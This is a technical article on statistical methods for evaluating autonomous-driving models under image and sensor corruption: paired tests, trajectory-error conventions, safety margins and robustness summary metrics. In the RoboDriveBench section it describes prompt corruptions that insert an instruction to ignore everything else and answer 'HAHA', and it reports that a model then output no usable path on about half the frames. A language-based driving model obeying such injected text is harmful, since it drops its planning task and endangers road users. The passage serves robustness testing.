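Over 972 pairs, the corrector raised the success rate on the hammer task by 13.5 percentage points (interval 9.4 to 17.7). It had no detectable effect on the other three tasks. The pairs came from 324 seeds with three repeats each, but McNemar's test treats them all as independent. Sheng and colleagues warn that its p-values may therefore be too small, and they rely on a cluster bootstrap over seeds.

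A driving test with several runs per route can use the same method. The tester first calculates the difference in collision rate for each route. If the car collides in one of three clean runs and in all three foggy ones, the difference for that route is 3/3 − 1/3 = 2/3. The tester then bootstraps by resampling the routes. With three seeds per route, the tester can also compare the clean runs with one another as a control, without extra runs. Gerstenecker and colleagues had these runs but published only the averages.

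In the robot study, pairing by seed reduced the noise very little. On the hammer task, the published rates imply a correlation of only about 0.08 between outcomes with and without the corrector, which narrows the confidence interval by about 4%. The correlation was weak because the robot's control model samples randomly. When the researchers fixed that randomness too, three repeats of 100 seeds gave the same outcome on every seed. They kept the sampling random in the main experiment because a deployed robot would also behave randomly. Testers of driving models have the same choice: fixing the model's random numbers makes the comparison more precise, but the result then depends on one particular sequence.

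The clean and corrupted drives in each pair should also run close together in time. When Sheng and colleagues ran identical code on the same 324 pairs in eleven rounds, success rates without the corrector differed by up to 14.5 points between rounds, while chance alone would explain about 9. They found no cause for this drift. If a tester runs all the clean drives one week and all the foggy ones the next, such a drift would look like an effect of fog.

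### When pairing is impossible

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated car that has to cross a junction through a gap in the traffic. They corrupted the list of vehicles that the perception software passes to the control software, for example by deleting a vehicle, inventing one or delaying the data. They ran each of 200 such conditions about 50 times, and did about 9,000 runs without any injected fault.

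The researchers did not archive the seeds of individual runs, so nobody can match a faulty run with a clean one that had the same random errors. They analysed the runs as separate groups instead. Injected faults roughly tripled the odds of a collision (odds ratio 3.09, interval 2.51 to 3.85). With more than 18,000 runs, the overall result is clear without pairing. Results for individual conditions are much less certain. The published odds imply a collision rate of about 1.3% without faults, so 50 fault-free runs would produce fewer than one collision on average.

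A paired design, in which each of the 10,000 faulty runs had a clean partner with the same seed, would have taken 20,000 runs, compared with the 19,000 the researchers planned. How much this would have helped is uncertain, because the simulator and the control software ran as separate programs in real time, and small timing differences could have made even runs with the same seed diverge.

The study would have benefited from a clean control with the fault-injection program switched on and the fault probability set to zero. In half of the conditions, the program decided once at the start of each run whether to inject the fault, with a probability between 1% and 50%. Averaged over the five probabilities, only about 18% of these runs contained a fault. Yet their average minimum distance to other vehicles was 1.73 m shorter than the 8.62 m measured in runs without fault injection. Even if every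 faulty run had ended with a distance of zero, the average would have fallen by only 0.182 × 8.62 = 1.57 m. If the program worked as described, something other than the faults must differ between the two sets of runs, perhaps the speed of the software or the time when the runs took place. The collision results show no such shift, since the odds of a collision at the two lowest fault probabilities were no higher than without fault injection. Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies report how many faults actually occurred.

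### Comparing the degradation of two systems

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether fog harms system A more than system B. System A collides only in fog on 13 routes and only in clear air on one. On the same set of routes, system B collides on 12 in clear air and 20 in fog. It collides only in fog on 11 routes and only in clear air on three. McNemar's test gives p = 0.002 for A and p = 0.06 for B.

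It is tempting to conclude that fog harms A and leaves B unharmed. But the two results are very similar, with 12 additional collisions for A and 8 for B, and they happen to lie on different sides of the 5% threshold. The researcher has to test the difference between the two changes directly. For each route i, this is

Dᵢ = (fog − clean for system A) − (fog − clean for system B)

where a collision counts as 1 and its absence as 0. The average of Dᵢ is 4/220, or 1.8 percentage points. If the changes in the two systems are unrelated, its standard error is 2.4 points and the 95% interval runs from −2.8 to 6.5. The data therefore don't show that A suffers more than B. If seven of the new collisions happen to both systems on the same routes, the interval narrows to between −1.5 and 5.1, which still includes zero.

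A difference of differences contains the noise of four sets of runs, so detecting it takes many more routes than detecting the effect of corruption on a single system. The usual calculation gives about 2,900 routes for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.8 points.

The data don't show that A and B are equally robust either. Sheng and colleagues call two results equivalent only if the 90% interval of their difference lies entirely within a preset margin of ±5 points. In the example, the interval runs from −2.1 to 5.7, so the result is inconclusive. In their own severity test, they added noise to the joint angles that the corrector reads. Its benefit stayed within half a point of the clean value at the three lowest noise levels and fell by at most about five points at the highest. None of the differences was statistically significant, but they conclude that a loss of a few points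 remains possible.

A system can also look more or less robust than another depending on whether losses are measured relative to the clean success rate or in percentage points. On the route pairs of Gerstenecker and colleagues, UniAD's success rate fell from 36.3% to 27.6% and TransFuser++'s from 78.5% to 61.1%. UniAD lost 24% of its successes and TransFuser++ 22%, so UniAD appears slightly more fragile. But TransFuser++ lost twice as many percentage points, 17.4 against 8.7. A system that fails on most clean routes has few successes to lose. Researchers should choose the unit before seeing the results and publish all four success rates.

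### What pairing cannot do

An open-loop test uses the same recorded frames throughout both runs, but in a closed-loop test the runs share only their starting conditions. If fog makes the car brake slightly earlier and reach a junction two seconds later than in the clean run, it may meet a lorry that had already passed when it arrived in the clean run. Fog would be the cause of a collision with that lorry, but the collision wouldn't show that the car failed to detect the lorry.

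The paired difference is still a fair estimate of fog's total effect on these routes, including chance differences in timing. To explain a particular collision, the tester can record when the car's actions in the two runs first differ and check what the car had detected by then. The runs also become less correlated once they diverge, so pairing probably helps less on a long route than on a short one with a single hazard.

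Pairing removes the differences between routes from the comparison, but the result still applies only to the kinds of routes that the benchmark's designers chose. All the routes in the benchmark of route pairs are in one simulated town. Its four strongest models lost 53.6% when they faced unfamiliar situations that required new behaviour, and 7.2% when they only had to slow down or stop for something that looked unfamiliar. A benchmark with more routes of the second kind would have shown a smaller average loss for the same models.

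## What does trajectory error show about safety?

Every planned path in an open-loop test has a trajectory error, but only a few in a thousand collide with anything. A few hundred recordings are therefore enough to measure small changes in error. However, the error measures only how far the planned path is from the one a human driver took, regardless of what was near either path.

### Two ways to average

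On nuScenes, a planner usually outputs six waypoints, one every half second for three seconds. If the planned position at step t is p̂ₜ and the recorded one is pₜ, the error at that step is the straight-line distance between them:

eₜ = ‖p̂ₜ − pₜ‖ = √( (x̂ₜ − xₜ)² + (ŷₜ − yₜ)² )

The average displacement error is the mean over all T steps:

ADE = (1/T) × Σ eₜ

Papers on nuScenes more often publish an "L2 error" at one, two and three seconds, followed by the average of the three. Research groups define the error at a horizon of h seconds, which is step 2h, in two ways:

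endpoint: L2(h) = e₂ₕ

time-averaged: L2(h) = (1/2h) × (e₁ + e₂ + … + e₂ₕ)

*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) pointed out that the official code of ST-P3 and VAD follows a different protocol from that of UniAD. Li and colleagues, the developers of MOVER, give UniAD's endpoint results, and Hu and colleagues give its time-averaged ones:

| UniAD on nuScenes | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | Average |
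|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, endpoint | 0.48 m | 0.96 m | 1.65 m | 1.03 m |
| L2, time-averaged | 0.44 m | 0.67 m | 0.96 m | 0.69 m |
| Collision rate, endpoint | 0.05% | 0.17% | 0.71% | 0.31% |
| Collision rate, time-averaged | 0.04% | 0.08% | 0.23% | 0.12% |

The time-averaged convention lowers the error by a third and the collision rate by more than half, without any change to the model. It counts the first steps three times, once in each horizon. Written out, the published average is

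( 11(e₁ + e₂) + 5(e₃ + e₄) + 2(e₅ + e₆) ) / 36

so the first second has 61% of the weight and the last second 11%. Errors usually grow along the path, which is why this average is lower.

The choice of average also affects how harmful a corruption looks. Suppose fog adds 0.6 m of error to each of the last two waypoints and none to the others. The endpoint average and the ADE both rise by 0.20 m, but the time-averaged figure rises by only 0.07 m.

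Mixing the conventions can reverse a ranking. GenAD, another planner, has a smaller error than UniAD under either convention, at 0.91 m against 1.03 m for the endpoint figures and 0.52 m against 0.69 m for the other. The survey by Hu and colleagues makes GenAD look worse because it lists GenAD's endpoint figure of 0.91 m beside UniAD's 0.69 m.

### Why distance from a human path is not danger

Imagine a recorded driver who passes a pedestrian at the kerb, 20 m ahead, at 36 km/h and with 0.8 m to spare. Three invented plans for the same scene show what L2 rewards:

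| Plan | L2, time-averaged | L2, endpoint | Gap to the pedestrian | Speed when passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m closer to the pedestrian | 0.50 m | 0.50 m | 0.3 m | 36 km/h |
| 0.5 m further away | 0.50 m | 0.50 m | 1.3 m | 36 km/h |
| Same line, braking at 2 m/s² | 2.10 m | 4.67 m | 0.8 m | 16 km/h |

The plan that nearly touches the pedestrian has the same error as the plan that leaves more room. The cautious plan, which slows down, has an error four to nine times as large because the car falls behind the human driver's position. If fog made a planner slow down sensibly, its trajectory error would probably rise.

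Published results also show that a smaller trajectory error can come with a higher collision rate. GenAD has a smaller L2 than UniAD under both conventions, but its collision rate is higher, at 0.43% against 0.31% for endpoints. If both evaluations used the same 15,357 checks as MOVER's, those rates correspond to about 66 and 48 overlaps, a difference that chance could explain. Li and colleagues also warn that collision checks may differ between papers.

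The Waymo Open Dataset for End-to-End Driving, a collection of rare and difficult recorded situations, includes a score based on which paths human raters prefer. In the results that Hu and colleagues compile, a model called HMVLM has a larger trajectory error over five seconds than Swin-Trajectory (3.07 m against 2.81 m) but a better rater score (7.74 against 7.54). OpenEMMA, a very poor model, does badly on both measures, with an error of 12.74 m and a score of 5.16. Trajectory error can therefore identify a planner that has gone badly wrong, but it is a poor guide to which of two competent planners drives better.

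### Predicting the path without looking

A moving car's recent motion predicts most of its path over the next three seconds. If a driver accelerates steadily at 0.2 m/s², a program that uses no camera and assumes constant speed is off by 0.1 m after one second, 0.4 m after two and 0.9 m after three. These errors average 0.47 m, less than half of UniAD's 1.03 m.

*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested a small network that planned from the car's own motion, without camera or lidar data. It performed about as well as planners that used perception, and its average L2 error was about 20% lower. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found that models given the car's speed and similar signals rely mainly on these and make little use of the images.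 The paper attributed this partly to the simple driving situations in nuScenes.

This shortcut makes a planner look robust to corrupted images. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) cites earlier work in which planners barely reacted to severe image corruption but reacted strongly when researchers altered the car's reported speed. It adds that such a result does not show whether the model failed to detect a hazard or detected it but did not act on it.

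Planners differ in how far they depend on the shortcut. BridgeAD, whose error more than quadrupled with blank images, clearly uses its cameras.

### A test without the camera image

In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the shortcut on the three-billion-parameter version of Impromptu-VLA, a recent language-based model. At each step the model receives one front-camera image and a text prompt that contains the car's state and its motion over the previous three seconds. The researchers did not retrain the model or change the prompt. They altered only the image, by replacing it with random noise, removing it, lowering its resolution, or deleting or shuffling the pieces the model divides it into.

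They measured the average L2 error on nuScenes and drove the model in the closed-loop simulator NeuroNCAP, with 30 runs per scenario. NeuroNCAP's safety score runs from 0 to 5, and higher is better. Some of the results were:

| Visual input | L2 on nuScenes | Safety score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal image | 0.311 m | 1.555 | 76.6% |
| Random noise instead of the image | 0.323 m | 1.471 | 73.7% |
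| No image | 0.333 m | 1.328 | 79.3% |
| Resolution lowered by 90% | 0.319 m | 1.066 | 85.0% |
| Image pieces shuffled in large blocks | 0.325 m | 1.680 | 73.1% |

Removing the image raised the trajectory error by 2.2 cm, or 7%, more than any other change did. A tester who ran only the nuScenes part with simulated fog would almost certainly find a tiny effect and might call the model robust to fog, although the test could hardly have shown a large one.

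The changes also rank differently by L2 error than by safety score. Lowering the resolution raised the error by only 0.8 cm but reduced the safety score by 31.5%, about twice the loss from removing the image. Shuffling large blocks increased the error and improved the score. Across the 15 changes the study tested, the correlation between L2 error and safety score is about +0.3, so changes with larger errors tended to have slightly better safety scores, though with 15 points this could easily be chance.

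He and colleagues report no confidence intervals for the closed-loop figures, and the model already collided in about three quarters of the runs with a normal image. Differences of 5% in the safety score are probably within the noise. The 31.5% fall is more convincing, especially as a smaller, 75% reduction in resolution also lowered the score by 27.2%.

A plan can have a small trajectory error and still be dangerous. In one run, NeuroNCAP placed a stationary vehicle on the path that the human driver had taken in the original recording. The model began to brake when it had the image, but without the image the car continued close to the recorded path, towards the obstacle. The plan made without the image would have the smaller L2 error when measured against that recording.

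Such results explain why the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats open-loop scores as auxiliary indicators of driving quality. They also show why a corruption test needs a run with blank images for comparison, since the effect of fog or noise on trajectory error means little without one.

### 1,996 scenarios and eight corruptions

*Lost in Fog*, by Abhinaw Priyadershi and Jelena Frtunikj of Nvidia, is the most detailed recent study of trajectory error under corruption. They tested Alpamayo R1, a ten-billion-parameter model that outputs a path and a short written explanation of it, such as slowing down because the vehicle ahead is braking. The path has 64 waypoints over 6.4 seconds, so its ADE is not comparable with the three-second errors on nuScenes.

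The researchers ran the model on 1,996 recorded scenarios, once with clean images and once with each of eight corruptions. With clean images the ADE was 2.00 m, against 6.32 m for a program that assumes constant speed in a straight line. The corrupted runs gave these results:

| Corruption | ADE | Rise | Reported p | Explanation changed | Path deviation over 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, σ = 10 | 2.01 m | 0.01 m | 0.637 | 18.1% | 18.8% |
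| Noise, σ = 30 | 2.07 m | 0.07 m | 0.020 | 35.0% | 48.5% |
| Noise, σ = 50 | 2.16 m | 0.15 m | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 45.4% | 61.0% |
| Noise, σ = 70 | 2.30 m | 0.30 m | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 52.7% | 70.6% |
| Darkness (brightness × 0.4) | 2.06 m | 0.05 m | 0.058 | 39.0% | 51.7% |
| Glare (brightness × 1.6) | 2.06 m | 0.06 m | 0.025 | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Light fog | 2.06 m | 0.06 m | 0.006 | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Heavy fog | 2.09 m | 0.09 m | 0.001 | 33.8% | 47.3% |

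The paper concludes from these figures that trajectory error grows linearly with noise and that some scenarios deviate far more than the average. It also concludes that a changed explanation is a warning that the path has changed too, since the deviation averaged 21.8 m when the explanation changed and 4.1 m when it did not.

The study has no run with blank images, so it doesn't show how much of the clean accuracy depends on the cameras. It also can't report collisions, as Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge, and they use the 5 m deviation as a stand-in for danger.

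The fitted straight line rises by 0.0048 m per unit of noise and accounts for nearly 96% of the variation between the four averages (R² = 0.957). But the error rises faster as the noise grows, with steps of 0.06, 0.09 and 0.14 m between successive levels. The line also predicts an error of 1.94 m with no noise, 6 cm below the measured 2.00 m. A curve proportional to the square of the noise level, 2.00 + 0.000061 × σ², fits all four averages to within 2 cm and matches the clean result exactly.

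Within the tested range, the line and the curve differ little. At σ = 100, the line predicts an ADE of 2.42 m and the curve 2.61 m. Priyadershi and Frtunikj compared the line with three other shapes and preferred it, but they call four points "a thin basis for asserting linearity" and recommend testing more noise levels.

**The 5 m threshold.** The paper measures deviation between the clean and the corrupted path as ‖T̂_clean − T̂_attack‖₂, where T̂ is the whole path. Taken literally, this adds up the squared distances at all 64 waypoints and takes the square root:

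deviation = √( d₁² + d₂² + … + d₆₄² )

If the two paths are the same distance d apart at every waypoint, the deviation is √64 × d = 8d, so a deviation of 5 m means the paths are about 0.6 m apart. If the paths start together and drift apart steadily, a deviation of 5 m means they are about 1.1 m apart after 6.4 seconds. Neither distance fits the paper's description of such deviations as "sufficient for multi-lane departure at highway speeds".

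The paper's own averages show that the deviation can't be an average distance per waypoint. The mean deviation over all corrupted runs is about 10.2 m. But on average the clean path is 2.0 m from the human's path and the corrupted path is about 2.1 m from it, so the clean and corrupted paths can't be more than about 4.1 m apart on average. Dividing 10.2 m by eight gives a plausible 1.3 m.

So the 70.6% under the strongest noise are probably paths that moved by more than about 0.6 m. Some may have moved closer to the human's path, and a path can also change because the car drives slightly faster or slower along the same line. The paper's test of explanations as an alarm has the same limitation, because it counts every deviation over 5 m as unsafe. The alarm caught 64.7% of these cases overall. Priyadershi and Frtunikj note that the alarm needs a clean image for comparison, which a car on the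 road doesn't have.

Alpamayo R1 chooses the words of its explanations partly at random. The researchers reset the random seed before each run, so the clean image always produces the same explanation, but this doesn't show how stable that explanation is. A faint corruption slightly shifts the word probabilities, and where two words were almost equally likely, the same random number may now select the other one. The rest of the explanation, and perhaps the path, can then differ.

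The 18.1% rate under the faintest noise may thus largely reflect choices that were almost evenly balanced before any noise was added. Comparing two clean runs with different seeds would test this. Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that most changes were substantive, with 98.9% involving a different action or object, but two clean runs could also differ in substance.

### The same conditions, run again

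*Lost in Fog* contains a partial check on its own results. A separate experiment compares the model with and without its written explanation, and the runs with the explanation repeat all nine conditions of the main test. These runs use the same model and nominal settings as the main test but produce different errors.

The largest gap is at σ = 30, where the ADE was 2.07 m in the main results and 1.97 m in the repeat. This 0.10 m difference is larger than the reported effect of six of the eight corruptions. In the repeat, noise at σ = 30 appears to improve the path by 0.04 m compared with clean images. The effect of light fog shrinks from 0.06 m to 0.01 m, and that of noise at σ = 70 from 0.30 m to 0.22 m. A straight line fitted to the four noise levels has an R² of only about 0.75.

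The 0.10 m gap at σ = 30 is probably too large to come from random word choice alone, since the reported p-value implies a standard error of about 0.03 m. Because both sets of runs used the same scenarios, the gap suggests that some setting differed between them. The two strongest noise levels cause harm in both sets, but the order of the weaker corruptions differs.

In the same experiment, suppressing the explanation raised the clean error by 0.30 m, as much as the strongest noise did in the main test. The researchers suppressed it by limiting the model's text to a single token, about one word. They caution that this changes how much text the model generates as well as whether it reasons.

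### A small effect with a small p-value

Light fog raised the ADE by 0.06 m, with a reported p-value of 0.006. The errors vary between scenarios with a standard deviation of 1.89 m, so an unpaired test would have a standard error of

1.89 × √(2 / 1,996) = 0.060 m

Without pairing, the 0.06 m effect would be exactly one standard error, giving a p-value of about 0.32 and a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.18 m. The reported p-value implies a standard error of only about 0.022 m, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.87 between clean and foggy errors. An unpaired test would have needed some 15,000 scenarios in each condition to reach the same precision.

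The paired test is the right one, but it can detect an average change of six centimetres over a 6.4-second path, and statistical significance does not make a change that small dangerous. A car 1.9 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.8 m of space on either side. Small differences in procedure can also affect the result, as when the change shrank to 0.01 m in the repeat. With eight corruptions, a strict correction for multiple tests requires a p-value below 0.05 / 8 = 0.00625. Light fog only just meets this threshold, and noise at σ = 30 and glare do not.

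Trajectory error can be measured in every scenario, but it is less closely related to what a safety engineer wants to know than collision rate is. A test can easily miss even a doubling of the collision rate, which would matter a great deal for safety.

### Tails and safety margins

The average error rises by 0.06 m if every path is 6 cm worse, which hardly matters. It also rises by 0.06 m if 20 of the 1,996 paths are 6 m worse and the rest are unchanged, which could mean 20 cars in the wrong lane.

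A tester can separate these cases by publishing the distribution of errors for both conditions, for instance the median and the 95th and 99th percentiles. The 99th percentile of 1,996 scenarios depends on the 20 worst, so it needs its own confidence interval. The tester can also count separately the scenarios in which the error rose and those in which it fell by more than a metre. Nearly equal counts would suggest that the corruption mostly changes which paths the model outputs without making them consistently worse. Under the faintest noise in *Lost in Fog*, 18.8% of paths exceeded the deviation threshold while the average error rose by only 1 cm, which fits that explanation.

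Averages over all scenarios also mix harmless situations with critical ones. The study's largest increases in ADE came in scenarios with a stop signal, at up to 0.36 m, and in those where the car follows another vehicle, at up to 0.34 m. The model's clean error was lowest when following, at 1.75 m. In both kinds of scenario, a position error along the road can matter most, but the ADE doesn't show whether the car was too close to the vehicle ahead or had dropped further back. Priyadershi and Frtunikj say that moderate increases may partly reflect appropriate caution.

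Safety margins address this directly. The minimum distance is the smallest gap between the car and any other road user along the planned path. The time to collision is

TTC = gap / closing speed

and estimates how long the car has until impact if nobody changes speed. A car at 50 km/h, 11 m behind a lorry at 30 km/h, closes the gap at 5.6 m/s and has a TTC of 2.0 seconds. If a corrupted image makes the planner place the car 3 m further forward, the TTC falls to 1.4 seconds. The same 3 m error on an empty road has no effect on safety, although it raises the L2 by just as much.

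Margins also provide more data than collisions because near misses are more common. VAD, for example, had hundreds of close approaches on nuScenes. On NAVSIM, which uses the PDM Score, the planners NaviHydra and SeerDrive have nearly the same collision subscores (98.7 and 98.8) but different time-to-collision subscores (88.7 and 95.8), according to a table compiled by Hu and colleagues.

In an open-loop test, margins take little computation because the software that checks for overlaps already has the recorded positions of the other road users. But a car that stops for no reason also keeps a comfortable distance from everything in front of it, so a tester should report how far the car travelled along with the margins.

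## How should results across many corruptions and severities be summarised?

A corruption study produces a grid of results for each system, with a row for every corruption and a column for every severity level. Ten corruptions at five levels give 50 cells, plus the clean condition. To compare robustness, researchers reduce each grid to one or two numbers, and the choice of numbers can determine which system ranks as more robust.

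In this invented grid, two systems drive the same routes with simulated fog and camera noise. The figures are percentages of routes with a collision, and the example ignores random variation.

| | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A, fog | 4 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 11 | 20 |
| System A, noise | 4 | 5 | 8 | 14 | 26 | 50 |
| System B, fog | 10 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 22 |
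| System B, noise | 10 | 11 | 14 | 17 | 20 | 23 |

System A collides less often than B with clean data, in fog at every level and in noise up to level 3. At noise levels 4 and 5 it collides more often. The usual summaries disagree about which system is better:

| Summary | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over the ten corrupted cells | 15.0% | 16.2% | A |
| That mean divided by the clean rate | 3.75 | 1.62 | B |
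| Worst cell | 50% | 23% | B |
| Area under the curve, by level number | 11.9% | 15.0% | A |
| Area under the curve, by physical strength | 18.7% | 17.9% | B |
| First level with a rate of 15% or more | 4 | 3 | A |
| First level with a rate of 25% or more | 4 | none | B |

### What each summary hides

The mean over cells gives every corruption the same weight, however rare it is on the road, so it depends on which corruptions the designers chose. If they added a second kind of noise with the same effects as the first, A's mean would rise to 16.9% and B's to 16.5%, and B would rank above A. Averaging over levels also hides how performance declines as severity rises. In *RESBev*, simulated snow reduced the score of a mapping model called LSS from 33.0 to 17.7, 8.3 and 4.8 at three levels, which average 10.3.

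Dividing a system's result under corruption by its clean result measures its relative loss, but favours systems that perform badly on clean data. Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, tested models that estimate hard-to-measure quantities, such as tyre temperature, from other sensors. The model that was most accurate on clean data had the worst ratio, with about 2.1 times its clean error under sensor faults. Brandt and colleagues average their ratios with the geometric mean so that a doubling and a halving cancel out. The geometric mean of 2 and 0.5 is 1, while the ordinary mean is 1.25.

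Some benchmarks divide a model's error rate by that of a reference model, as Hao and colleagues do. *RoboBEV* (2023) averages these ratios over all corruptions. Its extended version, *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), notes that researchers can choose a different reference. That choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose model C has error rates of 20% in fog and 40% in noise, and model D has 30% in both. Against a reference with 20% in fog and 60% in noise, C averages 0.83 and D averages 1.0. Against a reference with 60% in fog and 20% in noise, C averages 1.17 and D still averages 1.0.

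The worst cell shows the most dangerous weakness, but its collision rate also depends on luck and on how strong the designers made the top severity level. If all 50 cells had a true collision rate of 10%, each measured on 220 independent routes, the highest measured rate would average about 15%. Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, reduce this problem by drawing severities at random and averaging over them before picking the worst of eight faults. They publish the clean error and the worst error under faults alongside the worst ratio, because rankings by clean error can differ from rankings under faults.

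The area under the curve depends on what the horizontal axis measures. Using the level number gives each step the same weight. The second area in the table instead uses fog density or noise strength, and assumes that each level doubles it. The step from level 4 to level 5 then covers half the axis and dominates the result.

The severity at which a system's failure rate exceeds a set limit is easy to understand, but the limit is a choice, and moving it from 15% to 25% reverses the ranking in the example. Brandt and colleagues use a natural limit, the severity at which a model first does no better than always predicting the average. On the tyre data, one model's error rose by only 19% on average, yet it reached this limit at the lowest severity, 5% of the maximum. The cause may be their "hard fault", which replaces a sensor's whole signal with a constant at every severity, even the lowest.

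A summary can leave out most of the grid of corruption types and severity levels. *GraphWorld* (2026) reports a driving model's collision rates as 0.17% in snow, 0.16% in rain and 0.17% in fog, using a benchmark with 27 corruption types at five severity levels. Publishing the full grid in an appendix lets readers calculate any summary they prefer. Testers can calculate confidence intervals using the cluster bootstrap, with routes as the clusters.

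### RoboDriveBench and its two ratios

RoboDriveBench, which *RoboDriveVLM* introduced in December 2025, applies 11 corruptions to the nuScenes validation set. Six imitate darkness, brightness, fog, snow, rain and motion blur, at three levels each. Five change the text prompt of language-based models, for example by deleting words or by inserting an instruction to ignore everything else and answer "HAHA". The researchers tested seven systems and summarised the results with two ratios, one for trajectory error and one for collisions:

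MCL2 = (L2 under corruption / clean L2) × (1 + invalid outputs / samples)

MCC = (collision rate under corruption / clean collision rate) × (1 + invalid outputs / samples)

Both are percentages, and 100 means no change. The second factor penalises invalid outputs. Language models sometimes return text without a usable path, and the evaluation then leaves that frame out of the error and the collision rate.

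The collision results in fog, averaged over the three levels, show how much the ratio depends on the clean rate:

| System | Clean collision rate | Rate in fog | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.13% | 0.56% | 431 |
| DriveVLM | 0.29% | 0.44% | 153 |
| RoboDriveVLM | 0.14% | 0.17% | 122 |
| OpenEMMA | 0.58% | 0.57% | 100 |

UniAD and OpenEMMA collide about equally often in fog, but UniAD scores 431 and OpenEMMA 100. OpenEMMA has the best ratio despite having the highest collision rate. A rate of 0.58% leaves plenty of room to rise, although the paper attributes the good ratio to a high clean rate that limits further increases. OpenEMMA probably reacts little to its inputs. Its L2 error was 0.95 m in the clean condition and between 1.06 and 1.11 m in all 23 corrupted ones, including those that changed only the text. This uniform jump suggests that the clean run also differed in some other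 way.

RoboDriveVLM's clean collision rate of 0.14%, the denominator of its fog score, is equivalent to about 8.4 colliding frames out of 5,869. One more such frame in the clean run would lower the fog score from 122 to 109, and one fewer would raise it to 138. Even if frames were independent, a count of eight would be compatible with a true average from about 3.5 to 16.

Rounding adds to the problem. The published scores have two decimals, but they follow exactly from collision rates already rounded to hundredths of a percent. For a version of the model that adapts during testing, several scores are 92.86, which is 0.13 divided by 0.14 as a percentage. The next higher possible value is 100, so one rounding step moves the score by about seven points.

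RoboDriveVLM's collision score for darkness is 172, but this average over severity levels hides a sharp drop in performance. Recalculating the score by level gives 100 for easy, 95 for middle and 321 for hard. At the easy level, every error and collision rate in the model's table equals the clean value. The same level raised the error of a camera-only version from 0.43 to 0.51 m, so the images had probably changed, and the full model may have compensated with lidar and radar. Without the easy level, the score would be 208.

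The penalty for invalid outputs is too weak. When the prompt contained the "HAHA" instruction, RoboDriveVLM returned no valid path for 2,916 frames, about half the total. Its collision rate on the remaining frames fell from 0.14% to 0.10%, and the penalty multiplied the ratio of the two rates by only 1.5, so the final score was 100.95, almost the same as without corruption. The penalty can at most double the ratio. A model that returned valid paths for only a few easy frames, without a collision, would score zero, the best possible result. Counting each invalid output as a failure would avoid this, as would replacing it with a fixed response such as braking.

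The paper's frame count is also wrong. It gives 5,689 frames for each of 11 corruptions and a total of 64,559, but 11 × 5,689 is 62,579. The total fits 5,869 frames, so two digits were probably swapped. The score of 100.95 also requires 5,869, which is the 6,019 validation frames minus one for each of the 150 scenes. The stated 250 scenarios should therefore probably be 150. The total counts each sensor corruption once, although each has three severity levels. Covering all 23 conditions requires 134,987 predictions.

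### Modelling the whole curve

Testing each level separately against the clean condition ignores the order of the levels. A *dose-response curve* shows performance against severity, and a tester can fit one to all the runs at once. For a yes/no outcome such as a collision, the standard model is logistic regression:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = aᵢ + b × s

Here p is the probability of a collision on route i at severity s, aᵢ is the difficulty of the route, and b is the effect of one more severity level, which multiplies the odds p / (1 − p) by e^b. Statistical software usually treats the route terms as draws from a normal distribution and estimates only its mean and spread, rather than 220 separate values for 220 routes. *Consistent or Sensitive?* (2026) fits a model of this kind to the yes/no results of tools that revise code, with measured features of each change to the input in place of s.

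Suppose a system drives 220 routes at fog levels 0 to 5 and collides on 10, 11, 13, 15, 17 and 19 of them. Level 5 differs most from the clean condition, and even there an unpaired test gives p = 0.08. A test for trend combines all six counts. If xⱼ is the number of collisions at level sⱼ, s̄ the average level, n the number of routes and p̂ the collision rate over all runs, the Cochran-Armitage trend test calculates

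z = Σ (sⱼ − s̄) × xⱼ / √( p̂(1 − p̂) × n × Σ (sⱼ − s̄)² )

The numerator is 32.5 and the denominator 15.2, so z = 2.13 and p = 0.03. The rise is detectable because it continues across levels, although no single level stands out.

Logistic regression without route terms gives b ≈ 0.14 for the same counts. The odds of a collision rise by about 15% per level (95% interval 1% to 31%) and double over five levels. The fitted curve can also be used to estimate the severity level at which the collision rate passes a limit, such as 7% at about level 3.3. The rate would reach 10% only at about level 6, beyond the tested range, so the tester should report that the 10% limit was not reached.

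Both calculations treat the 1,320 runs as independent, although the same 220 routes were used at every level. Adding the route terms accounts for this and usually makes the estimate of b more precise.

The model assumes that each step up in severity changes the log-odds by the same amount, and whether this holds depends on how the tester spaced the levels. The tester can check the assumption by giving each level its own term and seeing whether the fit clearly improves. This check is weak when there are few levels. In *Lost in Fog*, for example, a straight line and a curve fitted the results at the four noise levels about equally well.

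### When more corruption causes fewer collisions

A collision rate doesn't always rise with severity. A car in thick fog may slow down or stop, and a stationary car rarely causes a collision. If the collision counts at six severity levels were 10, 16, 22, 22, 16 and 10, the trend test statistic would be exactly zero, although the corruption had an effect.

*AutoAgent0* (2026) shows this trade-off between collisions and stops without any sensor corruption. Its safety layer, added to existing driving models, tries to find a recovery manoeuvre when a collision threatens. On the route pairs of Gerstenecker and colleagues, most of the newly successful routes had previously ended in collisions. Some collisions became stops when the layer found no acceptable manoeuvre.

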